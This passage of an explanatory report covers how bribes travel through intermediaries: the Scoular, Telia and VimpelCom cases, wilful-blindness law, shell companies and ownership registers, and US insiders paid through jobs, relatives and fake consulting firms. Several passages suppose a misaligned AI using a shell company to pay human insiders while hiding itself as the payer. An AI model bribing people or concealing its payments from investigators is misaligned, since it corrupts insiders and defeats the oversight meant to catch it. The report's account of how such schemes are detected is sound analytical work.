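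Scoular authorised more than $400,000 in bribes and avoided more than $6.5 million in costs. At $2,000 per train, the bribes would have covered about 200 trains and saved roughly $32,500 on each. The FCPA's exception for facilitating payments covers payments to schedule an inspection of goods in transit, but not payments to an inspector to pass a train that has failed.

Scoular used a customs broker, as exporters routinely do, so it did not need to invent a consultancy. A reinspection fee also sounds like something a broker would charge. But in a June 2013 email, the broker, Carlos Alvelais, proposed a fee on every train so that Scoular would not face "a single risk of adverse determinations", according to the law firm Paul Weiss. In an August 2015 email, one of his staff reported that inspectors had found soil in a train but the train had been released anyway, and that Scoular's bill would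 include $2,000 for the issue.

Scoular accepted the facts in its deferred prosecution agreement as true, as Compliance Podcast Network's *Scoular DPA Part 5* notes. According to those facts, a sales employee and a senior manager approved the fees knowing that at least part of the money would be used for bribes. Scoular then repeated the arrangement with two other brokers, according to the network's *The Scoular DPA*.

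Alvelais pleaded guilty nearly nine months before the company settled, and was later sentenced to 18 months in prison. Paul Weiss notes that the public record does not show how DOJ learned of the scheme. Wicks reports in *Scoular to pay $10.2 million to resolve federal bribery investigation* that Scoular says it cooperated fully and has ended its relationships with the brokers involved.

DOJ also found that some of the money had benefited people linked to a drug cartel, without Scoular's knowledge. The company had paid for trains to cross the border and had no say in where the money went afterwards.

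Another grain exporter, CHS, considered a similar charge in 2017. A contract with customs brokers included an option to pay a $2,000 "re-inspection fee" for a second inspection of rail cars that inspectors had held. CHS said its compliance department identified the fee as a bribe, according to the Star Tribune's *CHS admits to role in Mexican bribery scheme*. A reviewer who asks what a payment is meant to achieve can therefore recognize a bribe even when it has a plausible label.

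| Case | Intermediary | Reason on paper | Amount | What the payer gained | Amount as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finkel | The executive's own consulting firm | Consulting | Over $14 million | A contract worth about $1.4 billion | About 1% |
| Bonny Island | A lawyer's company and a trading company | Consulting | About $182 million, including the agents' share | Contracts worth over $6 billion | About 3% |
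| Scoular | Customs brokers | Reinspection fees | Over $400,000 | Over $6.5 million in avoided costs | About 6% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because Scoular's gain was a saving and the others were contracts, which also cost money to carry out.

### When a payer "knows"

The two Scoular employees knew what the brokers were doing. Other payers say they hired an agent in good faith and did not know the agent would bribe anyone, so the cases against them depend on what counts as knowing.

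Under the statute, a payer knows about a bribe if they are aware of it, or firmly believe that it exists or is substantially certain to happen. Being "aware of a high probability" of the bribe is also enough, unless the payer actually believes that there is none. The high-probability rule is aimed at wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirming a fact one believes is probably true.

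Suppose a company hires a politically connected businessman for 3% of any contract it wins. A manager who signs the agreement without thinking about bribery is careless, but does not know of a bribe. If the manager thinks the businessman will probably pay bribes and tells staff to stop asking questions, the law can treat that as knowledge. A manager who suspects the same thing, investigates and honestly concludes that the businessman won't pay bribes has a defence, even if that conclusion is wrong.

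A consultant who passed money to a foreign official for an unknown client could know enough about the bribe to be guilty without knowing whether the client was a company, a government or an AI.

The best-known conviction involving wilful blindness is that of Frederic Bourke, a founder of the handbag maker Dooney & Bourke. In 1998 Bourke invested about $8 million with the financier Viktor Kozeny, who hoped to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatised it. Kozeny had arranged to give Azerbaijani officials a large share of the profits. The privatisation never took place, and Bourke lost his money.

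In 2009 a federal jury in New York convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the FCPA and the Travel Act, and of making false statements to the FBI. It acquitted Bourke of conspiring to launder money. The sentence was a year and a day in prison and a $1 million fine.

Two of Kozeny's associates, including a Swiss lawyer, testified that they had told Bourke about the arrangement with the officials. Prosecutors also argued that if Bourke did not know, it was because he had avoided finding out. They played a recording of a 1999 phone call in which Bourke and another investor discussed with their lawyers what would happen if they learned that Kozeny's people were paying bribes. Bourke had also joined the boards of separate American companies, which prosecutors said were meant to shield the investors from liability.

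### Does the standard punish carelessness?

Bourke argued on appeal that the jury could have convicted him for mere negligence. The worry is reasonable, because an investor who never thinks to ask and one who deliberately avoids asking may leave similar evidence. Warning signs also look more obvious once jurors know there was a bribe, so they may slip from "should have known" to "knew". The trial judge said at sentencing that it was not entirely clear whether Bourke was a victim, a crook or a little of both.

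The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. It noted that the trial judge had told jurors not to convict Bourke for being merely negligent, foolish or mistaken, and it found enough evidence that he had deliberately avoided the truth. The history of the FCPA supports this distinction. The 1977 version covered payers who had "reason to know" of a bribe, but Congress removed those words in 1988. The legislators who negotiated the change said that simple negligence should not be enough for liability, but that people who put their heads in the sand should still be liable.

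The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 2011 in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. It held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court said this requires more than recklessness or negligence. The FCPA's wording is arguably broader, since it mentions awareness of a high probability but no deliberate steps.

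The courts' reply is convincing as a statement of the law, which does not make carelessness a crime, but it is less reassuring about how juries apply the rule. The Bourke jury did not have to say whether it believed the witnesses who claimed to have told Bourke about the bribes or relied on wilful blindness, so the verdict does not show whether jurors distinguished carelessness from knowledge.

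## What a shell company hides

In the Finkel case, the people named as owners of the two consulting firms were close to the alleged scheme, so their names helped investigators. A shell company can make a scheme harder to trace, because the person named on its papers may have no obvious link to the money.

A shell company does little or no real business. It may have a registered address and a bank account but no staff or customers. Many shells are lawful, and people use them to hold a patent or buy a building. A front company does real business, such as running a restaurant or writing software, but also serves a hidden purpose. An ordinary holding company can look like a shell because it may only own shares in other companies, but those companies are real and its place in the group is usually on record.

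Suppose a company pays the data-centre engineer $20,000 for advice on cooling. If the company is a shell, a reviewer may notice that it has no equipment to cool. If it belongs to a holding company with several data centres, the advice makes sense and the group's accounts show who is paying. A front company that rents out servers would also have a use for the advice, so a reviewer could not identify it by checking whether the payment had a plausible business reason.

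The legal owner of a company is the person or firm whose name is on the shares. The beneficial owner is the human who actually owns or controls the company. For most small companies they are the same person. They differ when a lawyer or friend holds the shares for someone else, or when the shares belong to another company. Under the rules of European registers, anyone with at least 25% of the shares or votes generally counts as a beneficial owner, as does anyone who controls the company by other means. An official who owns 60% of a company that owns half of a second company has an indirect stake of 30% in the second.

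### The records that remain

A shell company hides its beneficial owner from people who can see only its public filings, but it leaves other records. It needs a bank account to receive money, and the bank records the date, amount and sender of each transfer. The bank must also establish who its customer is and who controls the account (a know-your-customer check). The firm that set up the company may have kept a copy of a passport, or at least the emails and card payment record of whoever placed the order.

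The contract also remains as evidence. If it describes a year of market research, investigators can ask for the research and the names of the people who did it, which a shell company with no employees will struggle to supply.

Prosecutors can order banks and formation agents to hand over these records, while an employer or a journalist usually cannot. But prosecutors must first know which company to ask about. If the shell, its bank and its formation agent are in three different countries, prosecutors may need help from three governments.

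### Telia and VimpelCom in Uzbekistan

Foreign telephone companies paid hundreds of millions of dollars through shell companies to do business in Uzbekistan. In 2016, Amsterdam-based VimpelCom and its Uzbek subsidiary Unitel admitted conspiring to pay more than $114 million in bribes between 2006 and 2012. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *VimpelCom Limited and Unitel LLC Enter into Global Foreign Bribery Resolution*, the money went to a shell company whose beneficial owner, as some managers knew, was an official with influence over the telecoms regulator. VimpelCom recorded the payments as share deals, consulting agreements and reseller transactions, among other things.

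VimpelCom's board had asked for a legal opinion on the corruption risk. Managers withheld crucial information from the outside lawyers, which made the opinions what the department called "worthless". Some of the company's managers already knew who was being paid, which was the most important fact about the transaction the lawyers were reviewing.

Telia, a Swedish company, paid more. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Telia Company AB Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017), it accepted responsibility for a scheme that involved senior management and about $331 million in bribes. The SEC's *Telecommunications Company Paying $965 Million For FCPA Violations* (2017) describes payments to a shell company for lobbying and consulting "that never actually occurred".

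The bribes ran from 2007 to 2010, Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported when Telia settled. In December 2007 the official also received a 26% stake in a holding company for Coscom, Telia's Uzbek subsidiary. The authorities said the corruption brought Telia $2.5 billion in revenue and more than $457 million in illegal gains. The bribes came to about 13% of the revenue.

| | VimpelCom | Telia |
|---|---|---|
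| Bribes | Over $114 million | About $331 million |
| Period | 2006–2012 | 2007–2010 |
| Reason on paper | Share deals, consulting, reseller transactions and others | Lobbying and consulting |
| Settlement | $795 million | $965 million |
| Subsidiary that pleaded guilty | Unitel | Coscom |

The settlements did not name the official. In separate court filings, US prosecutors identified her as Gulnara Karimova, the eldest daughter of Islam Karimov, Uzbekistan's president at the time. The Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of bribery cases, links one of her shells, Takilant, to both companies.

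Takilant was a Gibraltar company. Karimova was its beneficial owner, but its papers named one of her associates as the owner, and that name was enough to lead reporters to her. In 2012 Swedish public television reported the connection and the money that Telia had paid Takilant, and Swedish prosecutors opened an investigation. By the time VimpelCom settled, court records and media accounts already pointed to Karimova, as RFE/RL reported.

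Bank records showed where the money went next. US prosecutors said Karimova's associates had moved it through accounts in Latvia, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Ireland, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The transfers passed through American banks, which gave the United States jurisdiction. Prosecutors sued to confiscate about $850 million, and said VimpelCom, Telia and another telephone company had paid more than $800 million in total. Authorities in nine other countries helped the prosecutors.

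Identifying a shell company's owner does not settle whether paying that person was a crime, and court cases against the people involved have since had mixed results. A Stockholm court acquitted three former Telia executives of bribery in February 2019 because prosecutors had not proved that the recipient was a public official, according to Willkie (2021). Telia itself had admitted 17 months earlier that it bribed an official.

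In July 2026 a Swiss federal court convicted a former manager at the private bank Lombard Odier of aggravated money laundering and gave him a suspended sentence of 24 months. The court also ordered the confiscation of more than 400 million Swiss francs and fined the bank 3 million francs for organisational failings, a reminder that a bank's records are unreliable when its checks are weak. It dropped the case against Karimova because she is in prison in Uzbekistan until December 2028 and the Swiss time limit will expire before she can stand trial. La Télé's *affaire karimova : Lombard Odier condamné à 3 millions d'amende* (2026) notes that the judgment is not final.

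In Uzbekistan the payers were large companies with auditors, and the shells hid the recipient. If a misaligned AI used a shell to pay an insider, the shell would hide the payer instead. Investigators working back from the insider's bank account would still find a transfer and probably a contract, but the payer might not be a company like Telia, with ledgers to examine and former employees to question.

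### Two studies from before the registers

*The Puppet Masters*, published by the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, examines company structures in large corruption cases. It draws on 213 cases from 1980 to 2010 and on interviews with investigators, bankers and firms that set up companies. In 150 of the cases, or 70%, at least one company, trust or similar entity helped hide who owned the money. Those 150 cases involved about $56 billion in proceeds.

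Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) still cites the 70% figure as the share of cases involving "anonymously owned companies", although the original study also counted trusts and foundations. The study's sample, like the OECD's, leaves out undiscovered schemes. The figure is the share of large corruption cases that involve such entities. It doesn't show how many such entities are corrupt, so a reviewer who learns that an insider's client is a shell can't conclude that there is a 70% chance of bribery.

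The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman studied how easily someone could get an untraceable company. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. International standards required the firms to establish who their customers were. Some emails came from a supposedly low-risk customer, others hinted at corruption or terrorism, and others mentioned the international standards. The researchers randomly assigned the emails to firms, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

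The main results came out in 2012. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document. Mentioning the standards did not make firms more likely to follow them. Firms in tax havens were stricter on average than those in rich countries such as the United States, which suggests that a place's reputation for secrecy was a poor guide to how strict its firms were.

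These percentages are shares of the replies, and many firms never answered. The researchers also did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the order. The rules have also changed since the experiment. European countries had no general duty to keep ownership registers until 2015, and the United States had no federal law on the subject until 2021. The 48% is therefore not an estimate for 2026, and nobody has a comparable worldwide figure for that year.

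### The Corporate Transparency Act after its narrowing

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to end the anonymity of American shell companies. The law required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a branch of the Treasury, who owned or controlled them. FinCEN kept this information in a database that was open to police and prosecutors but not to the public.

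Most of that duty has ended. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already given it. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the rule spared millions of law-abiding business owners a burden "without compromising our national security".

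The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the rule. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses, and FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027. The plaintiffs include Delaware and Nevada, which are popular places to set up companies. They argue that FinCEN violated the Act and skipped required steps, and they want the court to preserve the database.

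The Act remains in force. MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that in October the Court declined to hear two challenges to it from business groups. A later administration could therefore try to restore the reporting duty with a new rule, although it would have to collect the deleted information again. New York has its own law for limited liability companies, but it covers less than legislators first intended, according to Pillsbury (2026).

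The main objection to the original law was its cost. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites FinCEN's estimates that 32.6 million small businesses would have to report, and that they would spend more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion doing so over the first two years. That is a modest four to five hours and about $900 per business, but the total is large for a law aimed at a small minority of them.

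### Who can see the European registers

A 2015 EU directive required member states to create registers of companies' beneficial owners, and a 2018 amendment opened them to the public. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted public access violated the rights to privacy and data protection. At least eight countries immediately suspended public access.

Since then the EU has built a narrower system that requires people outside government to show a "legitimate interest". Abbott Pugh (2026) explains in *Two months on* that the law presumes journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering have one. It presumes the same of people who may do business with the company, which might help an insider check a new client. Police, tax authorities and banks have separate access.

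Member states had until 10 July 2026 to write the detailed rules into national law. In September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27, including Germany, France and Spain, for failing to report that they had done so. Two months later, only Austria had both passed a law and set up a working system. Its authorities must decide on an application within 12 working days, and their approval is valid across the EU.

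Some registers are still open to everyone. In Estonia, anyone can search for a person as well as a company, which can reveal that two seemingly unrelated businesses have the same owner. The government acknowledged in November 2026 that it had missed the EU deadline. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* that, under the planned rules, owners could learn that a journalist had looked them up, but not which one. Соколова and Николов (2026) report in *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС* that Bulgaria will close its open register by 17 December 2027.

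| Where the company is | Can authorities look up its owners in a register? | Can the public? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, American company | Not in the federal database | No |
| United States, registered foreign company | Foreign owners only | No |
| Austria | Yes | Only with a legitimate interest |
| Estonia | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Bulgaria | Yes | Yes, until December 2027 at the latest |

People with a right of access to ownership data do not always get it. *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (Transparency International Ireland, 2025) reports that Ireland refused Transparency International's request. In Hungary, users had to identify themselves, pay a fee and download records one at a time.

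### Open registers, privacy and false filings

The best argument for open registers is that outsiders look at companies that prosecutors have no reason to investigate. In 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch searched Slovakia's public register and found the Czech prime minister listed as the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. If the register had been closed, the group would have had no power to demand that record from a Slovak authority. Similarly, reporters made Takilant's ownership public years before the settlements.

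Transparency International EU also notes that in 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its register, more companies closed there than opened, for the first time in the country's history. Owners may have left to avoid disclosure, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and the number of closures alone doesn't show how much either contributed.

The privacy objection is that an open register exposes honest owners to anyone curious about their wealth, including people with worse motives. A plaintiff in the 2022 case argued that publication could lead to kidnapping. Transparency International EU replies that the registers do not show a person's net worth or a company's assets, and that owners can usually give a work address. That answers much of the kidnapping argument, but the court was also concerned about the loss of privacy itself.

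The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that concern in September 2026 in a case about a Latvian law that put the details of all shareholders in public limited companies online, including their identity numbers. Anyone could download the data in bulk without giving a name. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), such data can reveal how wealthy people are and where they invest, and nobody can take it back once others have copied it. The law covered even the smallest shareholders, so it was much easier to challenge than a register of people who control companies. But the court has also found, according to eucrim's *ECJ*, that letting third parties see who is behind certain trust arrangements was a justified interference with privacy.

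Requiring a legitimate interest is a reasonable compromise for a reporter who already suspects a particular company. It works less well for searches that might find an unsuspected link, such as checking every company connected to one person.

Open and closed registers can both contain false filings, because they record what companies report, and someone willing to sign a sham contract may also be willing to report a false owner. Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* supports open access but questions how complete the French data are. Identity checks help with invented names. Britain, which has had an open register since 2016, began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. But a passport proves only that the named person exists, so a real person who lends their name to someone else will pass. The forms also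 assume that a human controls the company, which might not be true if an AI runs it.

A false register entry can still help investigators. It gives them a person to question and a record to compare with the bank's. In many countries, filing it is also a crime they can prove without first proving a bribe. In the VimpelCom case, the U.S. Department of Justice described the bribe money as under the official's "direction and control". Evidence of who gives instructions for an account can identify a beneficial owner who isn't named in any register.

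## Insiders paid through jobs, consulting work and relatives' firms

Most of the officials discussed so far worked for foreign governments, but American prosecutors have also charged people in positions of trust at home, including a contracting officer, a senator and a senior FBI official. These people more closely resemble the insiders whose help a misaligned AI might need. Some took bribes, while others hid outside income from their employer or wrote paid reports for a client that turned out to be a foreign intelligence service.

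### A contracting officer with a relative on the payroll

Roderick Watson was a contracting officer at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which distributed American foreign aid. He helped choose the agency's contractors. In 2025 Watson pleaded guilty to bribery, and three company presidents pleaded guilty to conspiring with him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *USAID Official and Three Corporate Executives Plead Guilty to Decade-Long Bribery Scheme*. Darryl Britt ran Apprio and Walter Barnes ran Vistant, both contractors in a federal programme for small businesses. Paul Young ran a subcontractor that worked for both.

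In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Apprio DPA with attachments* (2025), Apprio admitted that the three men had paid Watson at least about $1 million between 2013 and 2023 for his influence over 14 contracts worth $552.5 million. Vistant never received three of those contracts, which were worth $286.8 million. The other 11 were worth about $266 million and earned the two companies roughly $56 million in gross profit. The bribes therefore came to about 0.4% of the value of those 11 contracts and 2% of the profit, which is low compared with the OECD's cases.

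Britt and Barnes often paid Watson through Young. Around January 2020, the monthly payments rose from $4,000 to $7,500 at Watson's request. Watson had also set up a shell company that sent Young's firm fake invoices, so on paper the official was one of the subcontractor's suppliers. When Britt wanted to give Watson a $2,000 laptop, he suggested that Young bill Apprio for an "administrative fee".

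Other payments looked like personal gifts. Vistant admitted in its own settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2025), that Barnes had paid more than $30,000 for Watson's country club wedding in 2021. The next year Barnes used over $50,000 from a Vistant account to pay off Watson's debts, and sent another $60,000 through Young towards a house. Two letters to the mortgage lender described these sums as gifts. One falsely identified Young as Watson's brother, and the other falsely identified Barnes as a cousin.

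The companies also hired one of Watson's relatives. Britt thought it was too risky for Apprio to hire the relative itself, so Vistant did so in 2015 and paid about $76,000 in salary. In 2020 Vistant paid Young's firm to hire the same person, who earned about $196,800 there. The relative may have done real work and may not have known the reason for the job offers, but neither would have cleared Watson.

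Watson's text messages suggest a motive. In 2014 he told Young that his debts were mounting and that he had almost asked Britt for a loan. Four years later, on the day Vistant won its first contract, Watson complained that a monthly payment was "not the same as owning a business". Young offered to go into business with him, but Watson wanted to wait at least two years, until he was sure of future projects at USAID and the State Department.

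In return, Watson manipulated the contracting process in Vistant's favor. In 2018 he asked the Small Business Administration to let USAID give Vistant a $22 million contract without competition, although the limit for such awards was $4 million. He wrote in a memo that market research had identified Vistant as the best company for the job. The original research listed 18 capable companies, but not Vistant. Watson had Vistant added, and a colleague suggested keeping the old date on the revised list. The Small Business Administration approved only $4 million. Watson also approved a request concerning a security clearance for Vistant's premises, and in 2022 he gave Barnes USAID's confidential assessment of rival bids.

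USAID first learned of the scheme through confidential bidding information Watson had leaked, after a decade of odd deposits, gifts and invoices had failed to expose it. In late 2022 a former Vistant employee showed the information to a competitor, which reported it to USAID. The first inquiry missed the bribes. In January 2023 Watson texted Barnes that there were "no findings" and that they could never get lax again, and the payments continued. Prosecutors subpoenaed Vistant that August.

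### A senator and his wife's consulting company

In 2024 a jury convicted Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat who once chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, on 16 counts. The counts included taking bribes with his wife, Nadine, from three New Jersey businessmen and acting as a foreign agent of Egypt, according to The Hill's *Appeals court denies Bob Menendez’s bid to stay out of prison*. Newsday reported an allegation that he helped Egypt get access to $300 million in US military aid.

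The consulting company belonged to Nadine Menendez, who set it up in 2019. It received $30,000 from a firm belonging to one of the businessmen, Wael Hana. Egypt had given Hana's firm the exclusive right to certify American meat exports as halal. Prosecutors described the consulting work as a job with few or no duties. The payment was much smaller than the $14 million that allegedly went to the wife's firm in the Finkel case, but the couple also received cash, gold bars and a Mercedes-Benz.

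Paying a spouse leaves room to argue about what the official knew. The senator's lawyers told the jury that Nadine had kept her finances from him, and that much of the cash in the couple's home came from her sales of jewellery. The jury convicted him anyway. According to the New Jersey Globe, Judge Sidney Stein has since refused to return the jewellery to her because prosecutors could use it to rebut the claim about her sales if there is another trial.

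Menendez maintains that he is innocent and has appealed. In June 2025 the federal appeals court in New York voted two to one against letting him stay free during the appeal, and he began an 11-year sentence that month. A separate jury found Nadine Menendez guilty on 15 charges. She has appealed to the same court, but *Judge denies Nadine Menendez bid to delay prison* (Wildstein, 2026) reports that Stein saw "no substantial question of law" that would justify her release while she waits. Her 54-month sentence was due to start on July 10, 2026.

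### The FBI official and the jobs he hoped for

Charles McGonigal ran counterintelligence at the FBI's New York office until he retired in September 2018. He pleaded guilty in two cases, one about money he took while in that job and one about work he did after he retired.

McGonigal received at least $225,000 in cash from Agron Nezaj, an Albanian American and former Albanian intelligence officer. McGonigal admitted that Nezaj was helping him build relationships in Albania for future business there, according to VOA. LAist reported that McGonigal had asked for the money and appeared to advance Albanian interests in the United States. The indictment alleged that Nezaj later served as an FBI source in a lobbying investigation that McGonigal supervised, according to CBS News' *Former FBI official charged with violating Russia sanctions, money laundering*.

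That looks a lot like bribery, but McGonigal pleaded guilty to concealing material facts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired FBI Special Agent in Charge Sentenced for Concealing Information*. He had hidden both the cash and the nature of the relationship from the FBI. The charge did not require prosecutors to prove that Nezaj had bought any particular decision, which helps when a payment could be a loan, an investment or a favour between future partners. The judge sentenced McGonigal to 28 months in prison.

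The second case concerned Oleg Deripaska, a Russian oligarch whom the United States sanctioned in April 2018. McGonigal had helped investigate Deripaska, and while still at the FBI he began cultivating one of Deripaska's agents, hoping to do business after he retired. In 2021 McGonigal agreed to investigate a rival oligarch for Deripaska in return for concealed payments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Special Agent In Charge Of The New York FBI Counterintelligence Division* describes a contract between shell companies, with a forged signature, that kept Deripaska's name out of the arrangement.

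FBI agents from McGonigal's former division stopped the work after a few months. He had hoped to do millions of dollars in business with Deripaska. The court ordered him to forfeit $17,500. His 50-month sentence and the other one run consecutively and total six and a half years.

McGonigal's courting of Deripaska's agent would have been harder to find in financial records than anything else he did. An official who expects a lucrative job after leaving may already be inclined to please the future employer, even though no money has been paid yet. Prosecutors did not charge McGonigal with doing Deripaska favours while at the FBI, so the case is better evidence that officials have an opportunity to trade favours for future work than that he did so.

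### Consulting offers from foreign intelligence

In the next cases, a stranger, either a recruiter or a researcher, offered an American paid consulting work. The client behind the offer was Chinese intelligence or another part of the Chinese government.

Shapour Moinian, a former Army helicopter pilot, had a security clearance and worked for a US defence contractor when someone in China contacted him, claiming to work for a technical recruiting company. The person offered him consulting work for China's aviation industry. In March 2017 Moinian flew to Hong Kong, met the supposed recruiter and agreed to provide information about American aircraft. He came home with between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. Six months later, during a stopover at Shanghai airport, he handed over a thumb drive containing a contractor's proprietary information.

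The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Military Pilot Sentenced for Acting as Paid Agent of China* (2022) cites Moinian's plea agreement, in which he admitted knowing from the Hong Kong meeting onwards that the people he was dealing with worked for the Chinese government or at its direction. Some of the money went to his stepdaughter's South Korean bank account. Moinian falsely told her it was payment for consulting overseas and had her forward it to him. In 2019 he collected another $22,000 in cash.

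Moinian also lied on two government background questionnaires, in 2017 and 2020, by denying that he had close contact with foreigners or had been offered a job by one. He received 20 months in prison. DOJ did not explain how investigators had found him when it announced the plea or the sentence, though an FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Military Pilot Admits Acting as Paid Agent of China* (2022) pointed to Chinese intelligence officers' "extensive use of social media to identify willing targets".

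Kevin Mallory was one such target. He had been a covert CIA officer and had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, but by early 2017 his consulting business was struggling. He was behind on his mortgage and $230,000 in debt, according to Giglio's *China's Spies Are on the Offensive*. Then a Chinese recruiter messaged him on LinkedIn. The Daily Beast later found that a supposed headhunting firm connected with one of his handlers had no listed executives, and that its address was a Shanghai office space rented by the hour.

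In Shanghai that spring, Mallory met a man who said he worked for a think tank, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The FBI had believed since at least 2014 that Chinese intelligence officers used the academy as cover, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Man Arrested and Charged With Espionage*. Mallory said he quickly realized the man was a spy. He told the FBI this was easy for someone with his experience, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Virginia man accused of giving China secret U.S. documents*.

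Mallory said he received $25,000 for two unclassified "white papers" on US policy. But the trial evidence included surveillance video of him at a FedEx shop in Virginia, scanning documents classified as high as Top Secret. FBI analysts found that he had prepared at least five classified documents to send on a phone his contact had given him for secret communication. At least two were sent successfully, and one of the five contained information that could identify human sources. In a message quoted by the Synergia Foundation, Mallory told the contact that "your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid."

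The scheme began to unravel in April 2017, when customs officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport found $16,500 in cash that he had not declared, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘My object is to be paid’*. The FBI interviewed him the next month, and he agreed to let agents examine the phone, apparently thinking the messages on it were gone.

A jury convicted Mallory in 2018. The trial judge then threw out two of the four counts because they belonged in a different court, but still sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. An appeals court upheld the conviction in July 2022, according to The Federal Docket's *Fourth Circuit*. Mallory's clearance had ended about four and a half years before the trips to Shanghai, so checks limited to current clearance holders would not have covered him.

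### Dickson Yeo's fake consulting firm

Jun Wei Yeo, known as Dickson, was recruited this way and also recruited others. In 2015, as a doctoral student in Singapore, he gave a talk in Beijing on South-East Asian politics. People who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence officers. They soon wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", and over time their focus moved from South-East Asia to the United States. Yeo refused to sign a contract with the Chinese army but kept working for the intelligence officers.

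By 2018 Yeo was offering the money himself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which he accepted as true when he pleaded guilty in 2020, describes how an intelligence officer told him to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave the company the same name as a prominent American firm. He told investigators that more than 400 people sent their CVs and that 90% of them were US military or government personnel with security clearances. Both figures are his own, and the percentage may be a guess. He also searched a professional networking site, which kept suggesting more people like those he had already contacted.

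His handlers advised him to find out whether a candidate was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children. The statement mentions three of the people he recruited without naming them.

One was a civilian who worked with the Air Force on the F-35B fighter and had confided in Yeo about money troubles. This person wrote a report and told Yeo what Japan's purchase of F-35s might mean for the region. Yeo wrote up this information and sent it to China.

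Another was an Army officer at the Pentagon, who had answered the job advertisement. Yeo met him several times and asked for reports for clients in Korea and elsewhere in Asia. The officer wrote one on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo paid at least $2,000 for it into the bank account of the officer's wife.

The third worked at the State Department, disliked the job and was short of money. He wrote a report about a serving cabinet member for $1,000 or $2,000. He told Yeo he feared losing his pension if the department found out.

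Any of these reports could pass for ordinary consulting to someone who knew only the topic. But one of Yeo's handlers in Chinese intelligence told him to get classified information from the Army officer, and promised Yeo more money if the officer became a permanent source. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States, planning to make the request and admit to the officer that he worked for the Chinese government. Law enforcement officers stopped him at the airport before he could ask, and later arrested him. He received 14 months in prison.

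Someone later used the same approach to recruit Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst. Posing as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm, the recruiter found Schultz through a website for freelance work. An early assignment paid about $200 for a paper on lessons from the war in Ukraine for defending Taiwan. Schultz later supplied at least 92 sensitive military documents, for about $42,000 in total. In April 2025 a judge sentenced Schultz to seven years in prison.

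That month the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warned current and former federal employees about foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. In November 2025 Britain's security service, MI5, gave members of Parliament a similar warning about two headhunters' LinkedIn profiles.

### Who knew what

Most of the people who ended up in court were witting recipients, meaning they knew who was really paying them.

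| Recipient | Form of payment | Amount | What the payer got or wanted | What exposed it, or key evidence | Knew who was paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, USAID contracting officer | Invoices, cash, gifts, a relative's jobs | At least about $1 million | Influence over contracts | A competitor reported leaked documents | Yes |
| Menendez, US senator | Fees to his wife's consulting company, cash, gold, a car | $30,000 to the company, plus the rest | Political favours and help for Egypt | Cash found at home | Yes, on the jury's verdict |
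| McGonigal, senior FBI official | Cash | At least $225,000 | No specific favour proved | FBI investigation | Yes |
| Moinian, cleared worker at a defence contractor | Cash, and transfers through his stepdaughter | About $30,000 in cash, plus the transfers | Aircraft information | Not explained by DOJ | Yes, from the first meeting |
| Mallory, former CIA officer | Fees for papers | $25,000 | Classified documents | Undeclared cash, then his phone | Yes, within weeks |
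| Army officer recruited by Yeo | Fee to his wife's account | $2,000 or more | A report, and later classified information | Yeo's arrest | Probably not |
| State Department employee recruited by Yeo | Fee for a report | $1,000 or $2,000 | A report on a cabinet member | Yeo's arrest | Probably not |

The State Department employee knew something was wrong, since he feared for his pension if his employer found out. But Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia, so the employee may have thought he was breaking a rule about outside work, not helping a foreign government. His fear is therefore little evidence of who he thought would receive the reports.

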